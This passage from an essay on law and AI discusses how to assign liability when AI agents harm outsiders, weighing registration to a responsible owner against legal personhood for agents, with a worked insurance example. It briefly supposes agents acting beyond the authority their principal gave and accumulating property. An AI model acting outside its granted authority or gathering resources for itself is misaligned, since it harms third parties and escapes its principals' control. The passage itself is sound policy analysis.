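AI agents can also harm outsiders. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent to be registered to a person or firm that answers for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and it usually binds a principal only to acts within the authority she gave or appeared to give. If she told her agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which acts were outside its authority.

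### Whether a machine should answer for itself

The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, as the law already does with companies. It could then own assets, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Anyone it harmed would know whom to sue, even if its owner were abroad or impossible to trace. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes assigning liability through special companies called A-corps. These would also help identify which of many identical copies did the damage, a problem that doesn't arise with human defendants.

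The main economic objection is that owners could use such a company to shift risk onto others. Suppose an agent earns its owner $20,000 a year and has a 10% chance each year of causing $300,000 in harm. The expected harm is $30,000 a year, so an owner who had to pay for it would switch the agent off. If only the agent's own $5,000 in assets is at stake, the owner expects to lose $500 a year and keeps it running. Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive to switch it off, because an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $30,000 a year.

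Personhood could also undermine Korinek's first condition for human survival, that people keep everything beyond what machines need. Agents that hold property in their own names could accumulate it, and might eventually own much of the land in his example. *How to Count AIs* replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere whatever the law does, and that governments could redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. A legislature could also grant a limited form of personhood, letting an agent hold enough money to pay for the harm it might cause and requiring it to pass anything more to a human owner.
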